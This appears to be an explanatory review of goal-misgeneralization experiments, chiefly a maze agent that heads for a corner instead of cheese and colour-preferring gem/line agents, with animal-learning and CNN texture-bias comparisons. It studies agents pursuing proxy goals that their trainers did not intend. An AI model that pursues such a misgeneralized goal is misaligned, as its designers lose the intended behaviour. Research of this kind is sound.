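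A mouse may also have a firm preference in every maze but prefer the cheese in half of them and the corner in the other half. To check this, the experimenter can run the mouse through each maze 20 times. An indifferent mouse should go to the corner about 10 times in every maze, while a mouse whose preference depends on the maze should go there nearly always in some and hardly ever in others. The choice made by Mini and colleagues' network depends partly on the maze, since a few maze features help predict which target it will take.

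### The cheese signal inside the network

If the mouse goes to the corner, the cheese may have had no influence on its choice, or too little to change it. Mini and colleagues looked for a representation of the cheese inside their network, which processes a picture of the maze in a series of layers. About halfway through, the network has 128 *channels*, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers called activations, or 32,768 numbers in all. The researchers inspected these grids by eye and found 11 channels that track the cheese. In channel 55, for example, the positive activations move with the cheese when it is moved within the same maze.

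A channel could track the cheese without affecting where the mouse goes. The researchers therefore ran the network on one maze but replaced the activations in the 11 channels with those from another maze. If these channels influence the mouse only through the position of the cheese, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing. Activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the mouse act as if the cheese were in that other position.

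The researchers tried this in 200 mazes and checked whether the most probable move at the decision square changed. It changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The 11% means that the channels also carry other information that affects the mouse, so not all of the 40% is due to the cheese. We shouldn't expect the move to change in every case, because two cheese positions often call for the same move at the decision square.

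Mini and colleagues could also steer the mouse by writing a false cheese position into the network. Setting a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 often sent the mouse towards the matching part of the maze. They measured steering as the geometric mean of the probabilities of each move on the direct path to a target. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, this measure averaged 0.647 across all target squares when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers had not found.

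These experiments make it unlikely that the mouse ignores distant cheese simply because the network fails to detect it. The mouse sometimes ignored the edited positions, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese. When the researchers copied in activations from a maze with the cheese near its old training area, the mouse went to the copied position, but it ignored copied positions far from that area. The network evidently has information about the cheese that can change the mouse's moves, but whether it does depends on the position. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues.

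The two competing goals may not be cleanly separate, however. In the network's last convolutional layer, channel 121 is usually very active when the path to the cheese leads up. If the cheese is in its training area and the channel's total activation is above 30, the path almost certainly leads up. If the cheese is elsewhere, high activation is a much less reliable sign of this, but the mouse still goes up in 95% of such mazes and usually doesn't find the cheese. Channel 73 behaves almost the same way for moves to the right.

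Part of the mouse's apparent preference for the corner may therefore come from a cheese signal that misfires outside training. Suppressing channel 121 in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner raised the share in which the mouse found it from 40% to 52%, so the channel contributes to the error but is far from the only cause. A choice test would record a visit to the corner whether the mouse was seeking the corner or following a faulty cheese signal.

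### Two strategies in one rat

Psychologists have used a similar test on rats since the 1940s, as Goodman (2021) describes in *Place vs. Response Learning*. In training, a rat always starts from the north arm of a cross-shaped maze and finds food in the west arm. It can learn where the food is or learn to turn right at the crossing, and either works equally well. The experimenter then starts the rat from the south arm. If it has learned the place, it turns left into the west arm, and if it has learned the turn, it goes right into the east arm.

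The test was meant to settle a dispute between Edward Tolman, who believed that animals learn a map of their surroundings, and Clark Hull, who believed that they learn to respond to particular stimuli with particular movements. The results were mixed. Rats tended to go to the same place when the room around the maze was full of visual landmarks, and to repeat the same turn when it was bare. Stress and long training also made them more likely to repeat the turn. In 1957 the psychologist Frank Restle concluded that rats are not by nature either kind of learner.

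Packard and McGaugh (1996), in *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate-Nucleus with Lidocaine Differentially Affects Expression of Place*, looked for the strategy a rat was not using. They trained rats in four trials a day for 14 days and gave them one test trial from the opposite arm on Day 8 and another on Day 16. Three minutes before each test, they injected salt water or lidocaine, an anaesthetic that temporarily silences brain tissue, into the hippocampus or the caudate nucleus on both sides of the brain.

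| Injection before the test | Day 8 | Day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Salt water | Went to the place | Repeated the turn |
| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | No preference | Repeated the turn |
| Lidocaine in the caudate nucleus | Went to the place | Went to the place |

When Packard and McGaugh silenced the caudate nucleus on Day 16, the rats went to the old place again. Their knowledge of where the food was had survived another week of training, during which a turning habit came to control their behaviour. The untreated choices alone might suggest that the habit had replaced this knowledge. Packard describes the knowledge as "un-masked" in *Place Versus Response Learning Revisited in the Brain*.

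The rats with a silenced hippocampus split evenly on Day 8 because they could no longer navigate by place and their turning habit was probably still too weak to take over. This split doesn't mean that they had valued the two strategies equally before the injection.

Asem and Holland (2013), in *Immediate Response Strategy and Shift to Place Strategy in Submerged T-Maze*, repeated the behavioural part of the experiment without silencing any brain tissue. In their first test, 12 of 16 rats went to the place, and in their last, 13 of 16 repeated the turn. Each rat made only one choice per test, so these results show how many rats made each choice but not how often any one rat would make it. A network can run the same maze thousands of times, so researchers can measure an individual network's preference.

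When Asem and Holland filled the maze with water and let the rats escape onto a hidden platform, the order reversed. In the first test, eight of ten rats in one group and eight of twelve in another repeated the turn, but by the last test 21 of 24 rats went to the place. The strategy most rats use can evidently change with training, and their motive for running the maze affects which they use first.

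Geerts, Chersi and colleagues (2020), in *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making*, propose a mechanism that would keep both strategies available. Their simulated rat has a place system, which learns which places follow one another and where the reward is, and a movement system, which learns directly which movement to make in response to nearby landmarks. Both keep learning throughout, and the model gives more weight to the system whose recent predictions have been more accurate. The place system starts with an advantage because the rat explored the maze before any food was there. As the movement system's predictions improve, the model shifts towards it, partly because the researchers built in a bias towards the system that needs less computation. Partially disabling either system reproduces the pattern that Packard and McGaugh found.

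An experimenter can also reveal the hidden strategy without an injection. Geerts and colleagues simulate an experiment in which rats ate their fill of the food reward before the test and then switched from going to the place to repeating the turn. In the model, the map system adjusts to the food's lower value immediately, while the movement system adjusts only after the rat experiences the outcome again. An experimenter can therefore look for a second strategy either by removing the preferred outcome or by making it less attractive.

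Packard and McGaugh's test leaves some doubt about what "place" means. Whyte (2009), in *An Assessment of Response, Direction, and Place Learning by Rats*, points out that a rat starting from the opposite arm reaches the old place by heading in the same compass direction as before, so it may have learned to go west rather than to a particular spot. One way to separate these is to shift the maze sideways in the room so that the old spot lies at the end of the other arm. When Whyte moved the maze for the test, more rats followed a direction or repeated a turn than went to the old spot.

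Whyte's objection leaves open whether the rats were going west or going to the spot on Day 16. It doesn't undermine the finding that an older strategy had returned, since both strategies require a different turn from the one the rats had practised.

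## Position and distance effects in the cheese maze

The simulated mouse's choices depend on the layout of the maze, much as the rats' choices depended partly on the room around theirs. The mouse that Mini and colleagues studied reached the cheese in 71.4% of the 5,239 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. This rate is an average over mazes with the cheese at very different distances from the mouse and from the corner. The same mouse might score quite differently in another set of mazes, so the researchers tried to find out which distances matter.

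### Predicting the choice from the layout

They measured five distances in each maze, both along the path and in a straight line, which gave ten variables. The eleventh was the cheese's distance from the bottom-left corner of the whole picture. This differs from its position in the maze because the program surrounds small mazes with extra wall to fill the picture.

They then used *logistic regression*, which estimates the probability p that the mouse reaches the cheese:

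log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The left-hand side is the *log-odds* of reaching the cheese, which is 0 when p is 50% and rises with p. Each x is a distance, and the fitting procedure chooses the coefficients b. A negative coefficient means that the mouse reaches the cheese less often as that distance grows. The researchers fitted the formula to 80% of the mazes, used it to predict the outcome in the other 20%, and repeated this with many random splits. Always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time, so a distance is useful only if it beats that figure. The table shows how well each distance did by itself:

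| Distance between | Straight line | Path |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese and top-right square | 77.3% | 73.2% |
| Cheese and top-right 5-by-5 block | 77.5% | 73.5% |
| Cheese and decision square | 76.1% | 75.4% |
| Decision square and top-right square | 71.2% | 70.9% |
| Decision square and top-right 5-by-5 block | 70.8% | 70.8% |

All six distances that involve the cheese predict better than the baseline guess, and all six have negative coefficients. The distance from the decision square to the corner does not improve on that guess when used alone, and neither does the cheese's position in the whole picture, which has an accuracy of 71.3%.

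Mini and colleagues based their main analysis on three distances: the straight line from the cheese to the top-right square, the path from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight line from the decision square to the cheese. Together these predict the outcome in 82.4% of mazes, which cuts wrong predictions from 28.6% to 17.6%. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable, because the mouse picks its moves partly at random and the researchers ran it only once in each maze.

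The fitted coefficients are −1.405 for the straight line from cheese to corner, −0.577 for the path from the decision square to the cheese and −0.516 for the straight line between those two, with a constant b₀ of 1.355. The researchers must have rescaled the distances, since the mouse would almost never reach the cheese under these coefficients if distances were counted in squares. If one unit is a standard deviation and zero is the average, as is usual, the mouse reaches the cheese about 79% of the time in an average maze. This falls to 49% if the cheese is one standard deviation further from the corner, or to 57% if instead both distances from the decision square are one standard deviation longer. These percentages are only a rough illustration, because Mini and colleagues caution that the coefficients' sizes are unreliable and rely on their signs instead.

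### Distances that rise together

The sizes of the coefficients are unreliable because the two distances are correlated. Cheese that is a long walk from the decision square is usually also far from it in a straight line (the correlation is 0.886). If the two distances always rose together by the same amount, coefficients of −1 and 0 would give the same predictions as 0 and −1, or as −2 and +1. Only mazes in which the distances differ can show which coefficients are right. If there are few of these mazes, a little noise can change a coefficient a lot or even reverse its sign.

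The *variance inflation factor* measures this problem. It is 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of a variable's variation that the other variables can predict. Two of the three main distances are measured from the decision square to the cheese, and each has a factor of about 4.6. This means that 78% of each one's variation is predictable from the other variables, and its coefficient is roughly twice as uncertain as it would be without the overlap. Statisticians often treat a factor above 4 as a warning. The third, the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, has a factor of only 1.05, so its coefficient is much easier to estimate.

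The trouble is worse when a regression includes all six of the distances that beat the guess:

| Distance | Inflation factor | Coefficient with six distances | Coefficient with three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | 108.0 | −2.522 | −1.405 |
| Cheese to top-right block, straight line | 107.5 | +0.282 | |
| Cheese to top-right square, path | 7.9 | +1.142 | |
| Cheese to top-right block, path | 8.0 | −0.003 | |
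| Cheese to decision square, path | 5.4 | −1.200 | −0.577 |
| Cheese to decision square, straight line | 5.2 | −0.523 | −0.516 |

(Mini and colleagues print the −0.523 without its minus sign, which conflicts with their statement that the coefficient never changed sign.) Two distances that had negative coefficients on their own now have positive ones, and another's coefficient has shrunk almost to zero. The researchers kept the three distances whose coefficients stayed negative. They also ran regressions on 200 random subsets of the variables, in which the coefficients of these three rarely or never changed sign, while those of the others often did.

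One of the reversed signs may have a systematic explanation. In a maze without loops, the route from the cheese to the corner passes through the decision square, so its length is the path from the decision square to the cheese plus the path from the decision square to the corner. If a regression already includes the path to the cheese, the path from cheese to corner adds information only about the distance from the decision square to the corner. Its positive coefficient means that the mouse chooses the cheese more often when the corner is further away, as one would expect if distance weakens the attraction of either target.

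A reader of the team's first analysis suggested this explanation for a similar positive coefficient. The researchers regard such coefficients as statistical artefacts, since they appear only when certain other variables are in the regression. But when the path distance from cheese to corner is added to the three main distances, accuracy rises from 82.4% to 84.1%, the same as with all six. If the regression also includes the straight-line distance from the decision square to the top-right block, that distance has a coefficient of +1.239 and the path's coefficient falls from 1.099 to 0.038. This is what should happen if both variables stand for the mouse's distance from the corner. They may not predict anything on their own because the cheese and the corner both tend to be far away in large mazes, so the two effects cancel out.

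Maze size is a possible confound. The mazes range from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares, and only a large maze can have its cheese far from the corner. None of the eleven variables measures maze size. If the mouse gets lost more often in large mazes, some of those failures could appear in the regression as an effect of the cheese's distance from the corner.

### How well each effect holds up

Removing the straight-line distance between the cheese and the corner from the main regression lowers its accuracy from 82.4% to 75.9%. Removing the path distance to the cheese instead lowers it only to 81.9%, and removing the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese lowers it to 81.7%. These last two losses amount to about 26 and 37 mazes out of 5,239. They are small partly because the regression can largely substitute either distance for the other, so they are weak evidence of which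 one the mouse responds to.

The evidence is weakest for an effect of the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. When the researchers ran a second batch of 10,000 mazes, removing this distance from the regression did not reduce its accuracy, although their other results held up. They could not explain the difference. They also repeated the regression on 13 networks, including the main one, that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese in areas of different sizes, using about 550 mazes for each network. The path distance to the cheese and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner had negative coefficients in all 13. The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese had a coefficient of exactly zero in three networks and a positive coefficient in a fourth.

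Mini and colleagues conclude in their main text that visual closeness to the cheese activates the network's pursuit of it. They are more cautious in the appendix, and results from the second batch and the other networks suggest that this caution is justified.

### Lengthening the path by hand

An experimenter can separate the effects of correlated distances by changing one distance and keeping the others fixed. Mini and colleagues did this by editing the walls of individual mazes. The two small mazes below illustrate the method. S is the start, D the decision square, C the cheese and K the corner.

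```
Short path to the cheese     Long path to the cheese

C . . . D . . . K            C # . . D . . . K
# # # # . # # # #            . # . # . # # # #
# # # # S # # # #            . . . # S # # # #
```

The walk from D to the cheese is 4 steps in the left-hand maze and 8 in the right-hand one. The landmarks are in the same places in both mazes, so every straight-line distance is the same. The path to the corner is also the same, and the first step towards the cheese is to the left in both mazes. If the mouse takes this step less often in the right-hand maze, straight-line distances can't be the reason.

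In mazes the researchers edited, a longer path to the cheese made the mouse much less likely to take the first step towards it. Mistakes after that step can't explain this effect, though they may account for part of the path coefficient in the regressions, which predict whether the mouse reaches the cheese.

It is harder to change the straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese while keeping the path the same length. The experimenter has to fold or unfold the corridor, which usually changes the cheese's distance from the corner too, unless the new position is chosen to be equally far from it. The researchers made only a few such edits, with mixed results. They more often moved the cheese closer to the corner or further from it, and those edits supported the effect they had found in the regressions.

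An edited maze can still differ from the original in ways the experimenter didn't intend. For instance, the right-hand maze above has more bends and more open floor, and the mouse might respond to either. Testing several edits that lengthen the path in different ways would give better evidence than testing one.

### Two goals of fixed value

These distance effects are evidence about what kind of goals the mouse has. A simple possibility is that the mouse gives each target a fixed value and discounts that value for delay. A target at path distance d is worth V·γ^d, where V is its value on arrival and γ is between 0 and 1. A mouse with γ = 0.9 would value a target 10 steps away at about 35% of V.

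At the decision square, such a mouse prefers the cheese if

V_C·γ^(d_C) > V_K·γ^(d_K),

where C stands for the cheese and K for the corner. Taking logarithms gives

ln(V_C / V_K) > (d_C − d_K) · ln(1/γ).

This condition includes only the two path distances, because the mouse can't work out how long it will have to wait from a straight-line distance through walls. The mouse's preference for the cheese should weaken as the path to the cheese gets longer and strengthen as the path to the corner gets longer. If the path distances are fixed, reducing the straight-line distance to either target should make no difference.

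The effect of path distance fits this account. The effect of straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese contradicts it, but that effect failed to replicate. The effect of straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner is much stronger evidence against it. The regression with four distances includes the path to the cheese and the path from the cheese to the corner, so it indirectly controls for the path from the decision square to the corner. Even so, the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner has the largest coefficient of the four in magnitude, at −2.181.

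A weakness of this argument is that the regression assumes the log-odds change linearly with each distance. If the true effect of path distance is nonlinear, a correlated straight-line distance can account for some of what the regression misses. This could perhaps explain the small effect of the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. It is less likely to explain the effect of the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, given the large loss of accuracy when that distance is left out and the evidence from edited mazes.

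Two mazes show why it is hard to explain the mouse's behavior by assigning fixed values to the cheese and the corner. In one, the mouse made a detour of four squares to fetch cheese on the right-hand side of the maze. In the other, it passed over cheese only two squares from its start in the bottom left and headed for the top right. Suppose that the corner was 10 steps from the turning in the first maze and 30 in the second, and that the mouse discounts value by a factor γ per step. Taking the cheese in the first maze would mean that the corner is worth less than γ^(−6) times as much as the cheese, while ignoring it in the second would mean that the corner is worth more than γ^(−28) times as much. With γ = 0.95, the ratio would have to be both below 1.4 and above 4.2, and any other γ below 1 also gives a contradiction. However, the mouse chooses its moves partly at random, so an experimenter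 would need the move probabilities in many such mazes to rule out fixed values on this basis alone.

### Several tendencies or one complicated goal

The researchers think that the mouse has several tendencies whose influence depends on the situation, an idea they call shard theory. During training, the decision square, the cheese and the corner were usually close together in the top-right block, so the training algorithm reinforced moves towards cheese that was near both the mouse and the corner. In a new maze, the tendency to seek cheese would be stronger the more the layout resembles those in training. This would explain why the mouse goes after cheese near the corner and neglects it elsewhere.

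This network is unlikely to have learned only to go to the corner. During training, the cheese could be anywhere in a block of 25 squares, so a mouse that went to the corner and stopped would often have missed its reward. It also had to learn something about finding cheese, at least near the corner.

A more complicated utility function (a value for every outcome, which the agent tries to maximize) might still describe the mouse. The researchers suggest one that would produce both of the effects they are confident about. The mouse receives some value on every turn for being near the corner, plus a fixed bonus for reaching the cheese. It discounts future value and doesn't take into account that reaching the cheese ends the episode. A detour to cheese near the corner therefore loses little value, because the mouse stays near the corner while it fetches the cheese. A long detour is less attractive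 because it delays the bonus. The researchers doubt that such a model would predict the mouse's choices well in detail, but they have not tested it and accept that it should be tested properly.

A mouse with the single goal "cheese near the top-right corner" would be harder to distinguish from one with several tendencies, because the value it placed on cheese would depend on where the cheese was. The researchers object that a utility function that fits the mouse may need an odd mixture of maze properties, while separate tendencies might describe the mouse more compactly. That would be a reason to prefer the description with separate tendencies, but it doesn't make the two descriptions predict different choices.

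The two accounts could imply different behaviour along the route. A consistent agent that turns towards the cheese should normally keep going, unless it has made a mistake or learned something new. A mouse governed by competing tendencies might turn towards the cheese and then turn back, because each step changes its distance from both targets and so the strength of each tendency. The network's move probabilities at every square of the maze can reveal such reversals, which choices at the decision square can't. The researchers published maps of these probabilities for some mazes but did not use them to settle the question.

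Some readers of the analysis doubted that it would apply to more capable agents. One argued that the network was too weak for us to learn much from it, and that a stronger one would learn to search for a path and behave more like an agent that simply seeks cheese. The reader offered even odds that an agent trained with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment, would find the cheese in more than 90% of test mazes. One of the researchers replied that a network with a quarter as many channels in each layer had also learned to get the cheese every time in training, so limited capacity was unlikely to be the explanation. The researcher would have been somewhat surprised by a success rate above 90% and very surprised by one above 99%.

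The same reader thought broader training might be enough. For example, the cheese could also appear in a second block at the bottom right, or in 25 squares scattered over the whole maze instead of grouped in one corner. The researcher agreed that scattering the squares had a good chance of producing something closer to a general cheese-seeker. They disagreed mainly about whether a better algorithm would produce one without changing where the cheese appeared. An agent that plans better can still have learned the wrong goal, so success at finding paths wouldn't settle this.

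### What the mouse treats as the corner

"The corner" is the experimenter's description of where the mouse goes, but the mouse may have learned something slightly different. It might be heading for the top-right square, generally preferring to move up and to the right, or looking for a particular arrangement of walls, all of which lead to the same place in most mazes.

In some mazes, the mouse evidently isn't just seeking the top-right square. Mini and colleagues show one in which it settles towards the bottom right, well short of the top-right block. They also found that opening a path to a higher square in the top right strengthened the mouse's attraction to that area. A mouse that simply sought the top-right square should have gone there in both versions. Some channels misfire in favour of up and right when the cheese is outside its training area, which also fits a preference for directions.

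Langosco and colleagues call the corner in their cheese maze a *location proxy* and the right-hand side in their coin game a *directional proxy*. Their test with the permeable end wall, described earlier, supports the second label. The agent never stopped at the wall in 114 attempts. If it had a 2.6% chance of stopping each time, there would be only about a 5% chance of this result, so reaching the wall can hardly be its main goal. The result also counts against the agent having headed for the coin's old place, just in front of the wall.

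An experimenter could run similar tests in the cheese maze:

| What the mouse may be pursuing | Test maze | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The top-right square | The only route there begins with several steps left and down | Takes the route |
| Moves up and to the right | The same maze, with a dead end leading up and right | Goes into the dead end and stays there |
| A corner formed by thick walls | Blocks of wall form a false corner in the middle of the maze | Stops at the false corner |

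A mouse that enters the dead end and comes out again may have made a mistake, so the experimenter should record where it finally settles. That position affects whether the episode counts as a choice of the proxy. For example, if the mouse's learned goal is to move right, an episode that ends at the bottom right counts as a choice of the proxy, even though the mouse never reached the corner.

### Separating preference from distance

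The simplest precaution is to make the targets equally far from the decision square, both along the path and in a straight line, as in the T-shaped maze described earlier. But each such maze has only one distance between the cheese and the corner, and this is the distance that best predicts the mouse's choice. A result from one maze therefore applies only to cheese at about that distance from the corner. To test other distances, the experimenter has to build several mazes with the cheese closer to the corner or further away, while keeping the path lengths the same.

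The experimenter can choose the distances so that they don't rise together. For instance, three path lengths to the cheese, three straight-line distances from the decision square and three distances from cheese to corner give 27 combinations, and building the same number of mazes for each makes the three distances uncorrelated. The inflation factor would then fall from 4.64 to 1, so with the same spread of distances, about 1,130 such mazes would estimate the effect of path distance as precisely as the 5,239 random ones. Some combinations may be impossible, since a path can't be shorter than the straight line between its ends and all three landmarks have to fit in the maze, but even a partly balanced design reduces the correlations.

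When both targets are objects, the experimenter can run each maze twice with the objects swapped. Suppose the mouse's preference for a gem over a line adds u to the log-odds of heading for the gem, and the layout adds L to the log-odds of going left. The log-odds of heading for the gem are then u + L when it is on the left and u − L after the swap, so averaging the two gives u and removes the layout effect. If the experimenter averages the choice rates instead, a strong layout effect makes the preference look weaker than it is. For example, if u is 1 and L is 2, the mouse heads for the gem 95% of the time in one version and 27% in the other. The average rate is 61%, whereas a layout without bias would give 73%.

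The experimenter can rotate the maze as well as mirror it. Turning the T-shaped maze upside down puts the mouse's start at the top, the cheese in the bottom-right corner and an empty square in the bottom-left, so neither arm ends in the top-right corner. If the mouse still avoids the cheese, the old result may have had more to do with the cheese or the route than with the corner at the end of the other arm. But a mouse that has learned to move up may try to stay near the start, so the experimenter should also check whether it can reach cheese in the lower part of the maze when no other route is open.

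Mini and colleagues' mouse always starts at the bottom left, so it always has to travel up and to the right overall to reach the top-right corner. Randomizing the starting square helps the experimenter tell a preference for the corner from a habit of moving in one direction, because the routes from the top left and the bottom right involve different directions. The mouse may be less competent from these new starts, so the experimenter can use runs with the cheese in its training area to check whether it can still navigate from them.

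Even a carefully built set of mazes will have some variation in distance, and the experimenter can include this in the analysis:

log-odds of the first step towards the cheese = b₀ + b₁(d_K − d_C) + b₂(s_K − s_C) + b₃(s_CK − m).

Here d and s are the path and straight-line distances from the decision square to each target, s_CK is the straight-line distance between the targets, and m is a typical value of s_CK. If discounting for delay is the only distance effect, b₁ should be positive and b₂ and b₃ should be close to zero. The constant b₀ is the mouse's preference when the targets are equally far away and the cheese is at distance m from the corner. For a mouse like the one Mini and colleagues studied, b₀ would change with m, so an experimenter who reports a preference for the cheese should also report where the cheese was.

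## When one target is easier to see than the other

Even when two targets are equally far away, an agent may take one of them because it can't see the other. This could have happened in Langosco and colleagues' gem-and-line test. A mouse trained to reach a yellow line took a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, so it seemed to prefer colour to shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek examined the network's input images and found that the red line was often missing.

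### Objects that vanish

The game draws each maze as an image of 512 by 512 pixels, then shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the network. In a maze of 25 by 25 squares, this leaves each square only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 random levels, the shrinking erased the line in about half and the gem in about 20%. An object that remained visible covered only one to four coloured pixels. The two yellows were also slightly different shades, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it.

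A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a mouse has no preference, heads for whichever object it can see, and picks at random if it can see both or neither. It will choose the gem with probability

1/2 + (0.8 − 0.5)/2 = 65%,

whether or not the two objects tend to vanish in the same levels. Poor visibility could therefore make an indifferent mouse look as if it moderately preferred the gem, but it can't account for a rate of 89%.

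The yellow line presumably vanished just as often during training. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the mouse may therefore have learned both to go to a goal it can see and to search for one it can't, for example by following the left-hand wall. If so, the results of some test episodes depended on where the search happened to lead.

### Equal objects and a hundred agents

To remove these differences, Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects in pure colours and used their 5-by-5 mazes, where both shapes remain visible after shrinking. Training an agent now took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. The first agent they trained to reach a yellow line again preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so the original result did not depend on vanishing objects.

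They then trained 100 agents that differed only in their *training seed*, the random number that fixes a network's starting weights and its training levels. They tested every agent on the same 1,000 new levels. With that many episodes, the sampling error in one agent's choice rate is at most about 1.6 percentage points, so large differences between agents are real. The researchers also varied the colour of the line:

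| Line offered with the yellow gem | What the agents chose | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Most strongly preferred the gem, several had no preference | Mostly intact |
| Green | Many preferred the line, others the gem | Mostly intact |
| Blue | The gem | Some agents became much slower |

Many of the agents that had passed over the red line chose the green one, although an agent that simply valued yellow above the shape of a line should reject a green line as readily as a red one. Preferences also varied with the seed: agents 3016 and 3472, named after their seeds, were both fully competent, but 3016 preferred the green line and 3472 preferred the yellow gem.

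### What yellow is made of

The network receives each picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue light. These are the picture's *colour channels*, and their values run from 0 to 255. Yellow is a mixture of red and green:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Yellow gem | 255 | 255 | 0 |
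| Red line | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 255 | 0 |
| Blue line | 0 | 0 | 255 |
| Black background | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent can find a yellow line by reading the red channel, the green channel or both, and training rewards all of these equally. In a maze with a black background, an agent that reads only the green channel can't see a red line, so if it has to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it goes to the gem. If the line is green, the agent can see both objects equally well, and the line also has the familiar shape. An agent that reads only the red channel can see the red line and the gem, but not the green line.

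Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose that this explains much of the variation between agents. If agents were equally likely to learn either channel, about as many should prefer the red line to the gem as prefer the green line to the gem, but few preferred the red line. The researchers suspected that the background textures caused this difference, because their colours are unevenly distributed over the channels. Textures also make the blue channel usable, because a yellow line appears in it as a dark shape on a lighter background. When the researchers trained 100 new agents with plain black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines became much more alike.

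These agents next chose between a red line and a green line, which both had the right shape and differed only in colour. The agents split roughly evenly. Many had no strong preference, which suggests that they read both channels. The agents that preferred the red line were somewhat less competent in this test than those that preferred the green one, perhaps because of the colours of the walls or the mouse.

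If the channel explanation is right, an agent that prefers the green line to the red line should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line, because the red line is invisible to it in both tests. The researchers checked this with a regression across the 100 agents and found that an agent's choice between the two lines accounts for 56% of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line (R² = 0.56). Much of the apparent preference for colour over shape therefore came from which channel the agent had learned to read.

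Sampling error is too small to explain most of the other 44%. Some of it may come from the relationship being nonlinear, but some agents clearly don't fit the explanation. Agent 8894 preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. If it had responded only to the green channel, it would have chosen the gem over the red line. The researchers suggest that it had learned the line's shape, and that it preferred green but gave more weight to shape.

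The researchers could not explain the result of another experiment. They trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where the goal appears only in the red channel. They then offered these agents a yellow line and a red gem, which are equally bright in that channel. An agent that reads only the red channel can tell the two apart only by shape, so the researchers expected no misgeneralization. Instead, about half the agents went for the gem. They may have avoided the yellow line because it contains green, which their training goal never did, but no experiment has tested this.

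These results make it harder to separate what an agent can see from what it wants. An agent that ignores the red channel doesn't see a red line, so passing over the line doesn't show that it prefers the other object. This is still goal misgeneralization if the designer wanted lines. But an agent that ignores the red channel should behave differently from one with a general preference for yellow, as the test with the green line showed.

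### Rare agents and lost agents

Since the seed alone could change an agent's goal, Ramanauskas and Şimşek went looking for rare outcomes. They trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background, which has a value of 255 in every channel and so can be learned in more ways than a yellow one. They tested each agent with 11 pairs of objects, in 1,000 levels per pair, and found several outliers:

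- Agent 439 was the only one that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent.
- Agents 56 and 3824 did not prefer their original white line to a yellow one. The two lines differ only in the blue channel, which these agents seem to ignore.
- Agent 2875 did worse than an agent that moves at random when both lines were pure red, green or blue.
- Agent 9510 lost much of its competence when the maze contained two white lines, each identical to its training goal.

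A search through so many measurements will turn up some oddities by chance. Agent 6406 preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, but so slightly that the researchers attribute this cycle to sampling error. A strong preference over 1,000 levels needs another explanation, but it is hard to know how common such agents are, because one case among 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 20,000. If the rate is 1 in 500, an experimenter who trains 100 agents has an 18% chance of including one, and would need about 1,500 agents for a 95% chance. Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider it infeasible to train frontier AI models repeatedly in this way. They warn that a finding about one trained model might not hold for another that differs only in its seed.

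Average episode length again helps to tell an agent with unusual preferences from one that is lost. Agent 2875's choices between single-colour lines mean little, because it took longer to reach either line than a random agent would. But an episode can be fairly short even when the agent can't see its target. When both objects were invisible, some agents touched one after an average of 38 steps, compared with 96 for random movement. They must have searched efficiently, but the researchers don't know how.

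### Cats with elephant skin

Researchers who study image classifiers have had a similar dispute over a forced choice between shape and texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs) trained to label photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. They made *cue-conflict images*, which combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. From 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures, they made 1,280 of them in 16 categories.

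Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape in 95.9% of cases, while ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, chose it in 22.1%. The three other networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

Before combining the pictures, the researchers checked that all four networks classified every one of them correctly. This detection test was stricter for texture than for shape. The texture pictures contained only texture, but the object pictures contained both shape and texture, so a network could pass without being able to recognize shape alone. The networks did much worse than people at recognizing the objects as black silhouettes. Geirhos and colleagues note that CNNs cope badly with unfamiliar kinds of picture, and they designed the cue-conflict images partly to avoid this problem.

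The texture also covered the whole image, while the shape took up only part of it. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, masked the textured background of the same images, and ResNet-50's shape choices rose from 21% to 66%. When they also halved the size of the object, shape choices rose to 88%, although the network then gave one of the two expected answers for only 57% of the images instead of 66%. The same network's measured preference therefore depended heavily on how much of each cue the image contained. Wolff and Wolff also trained networks on simple synthetic images of shapes, colours and textures. Those networks preferred whichever features covered more pixels, and the preference reversed when they swapped the large and small features.

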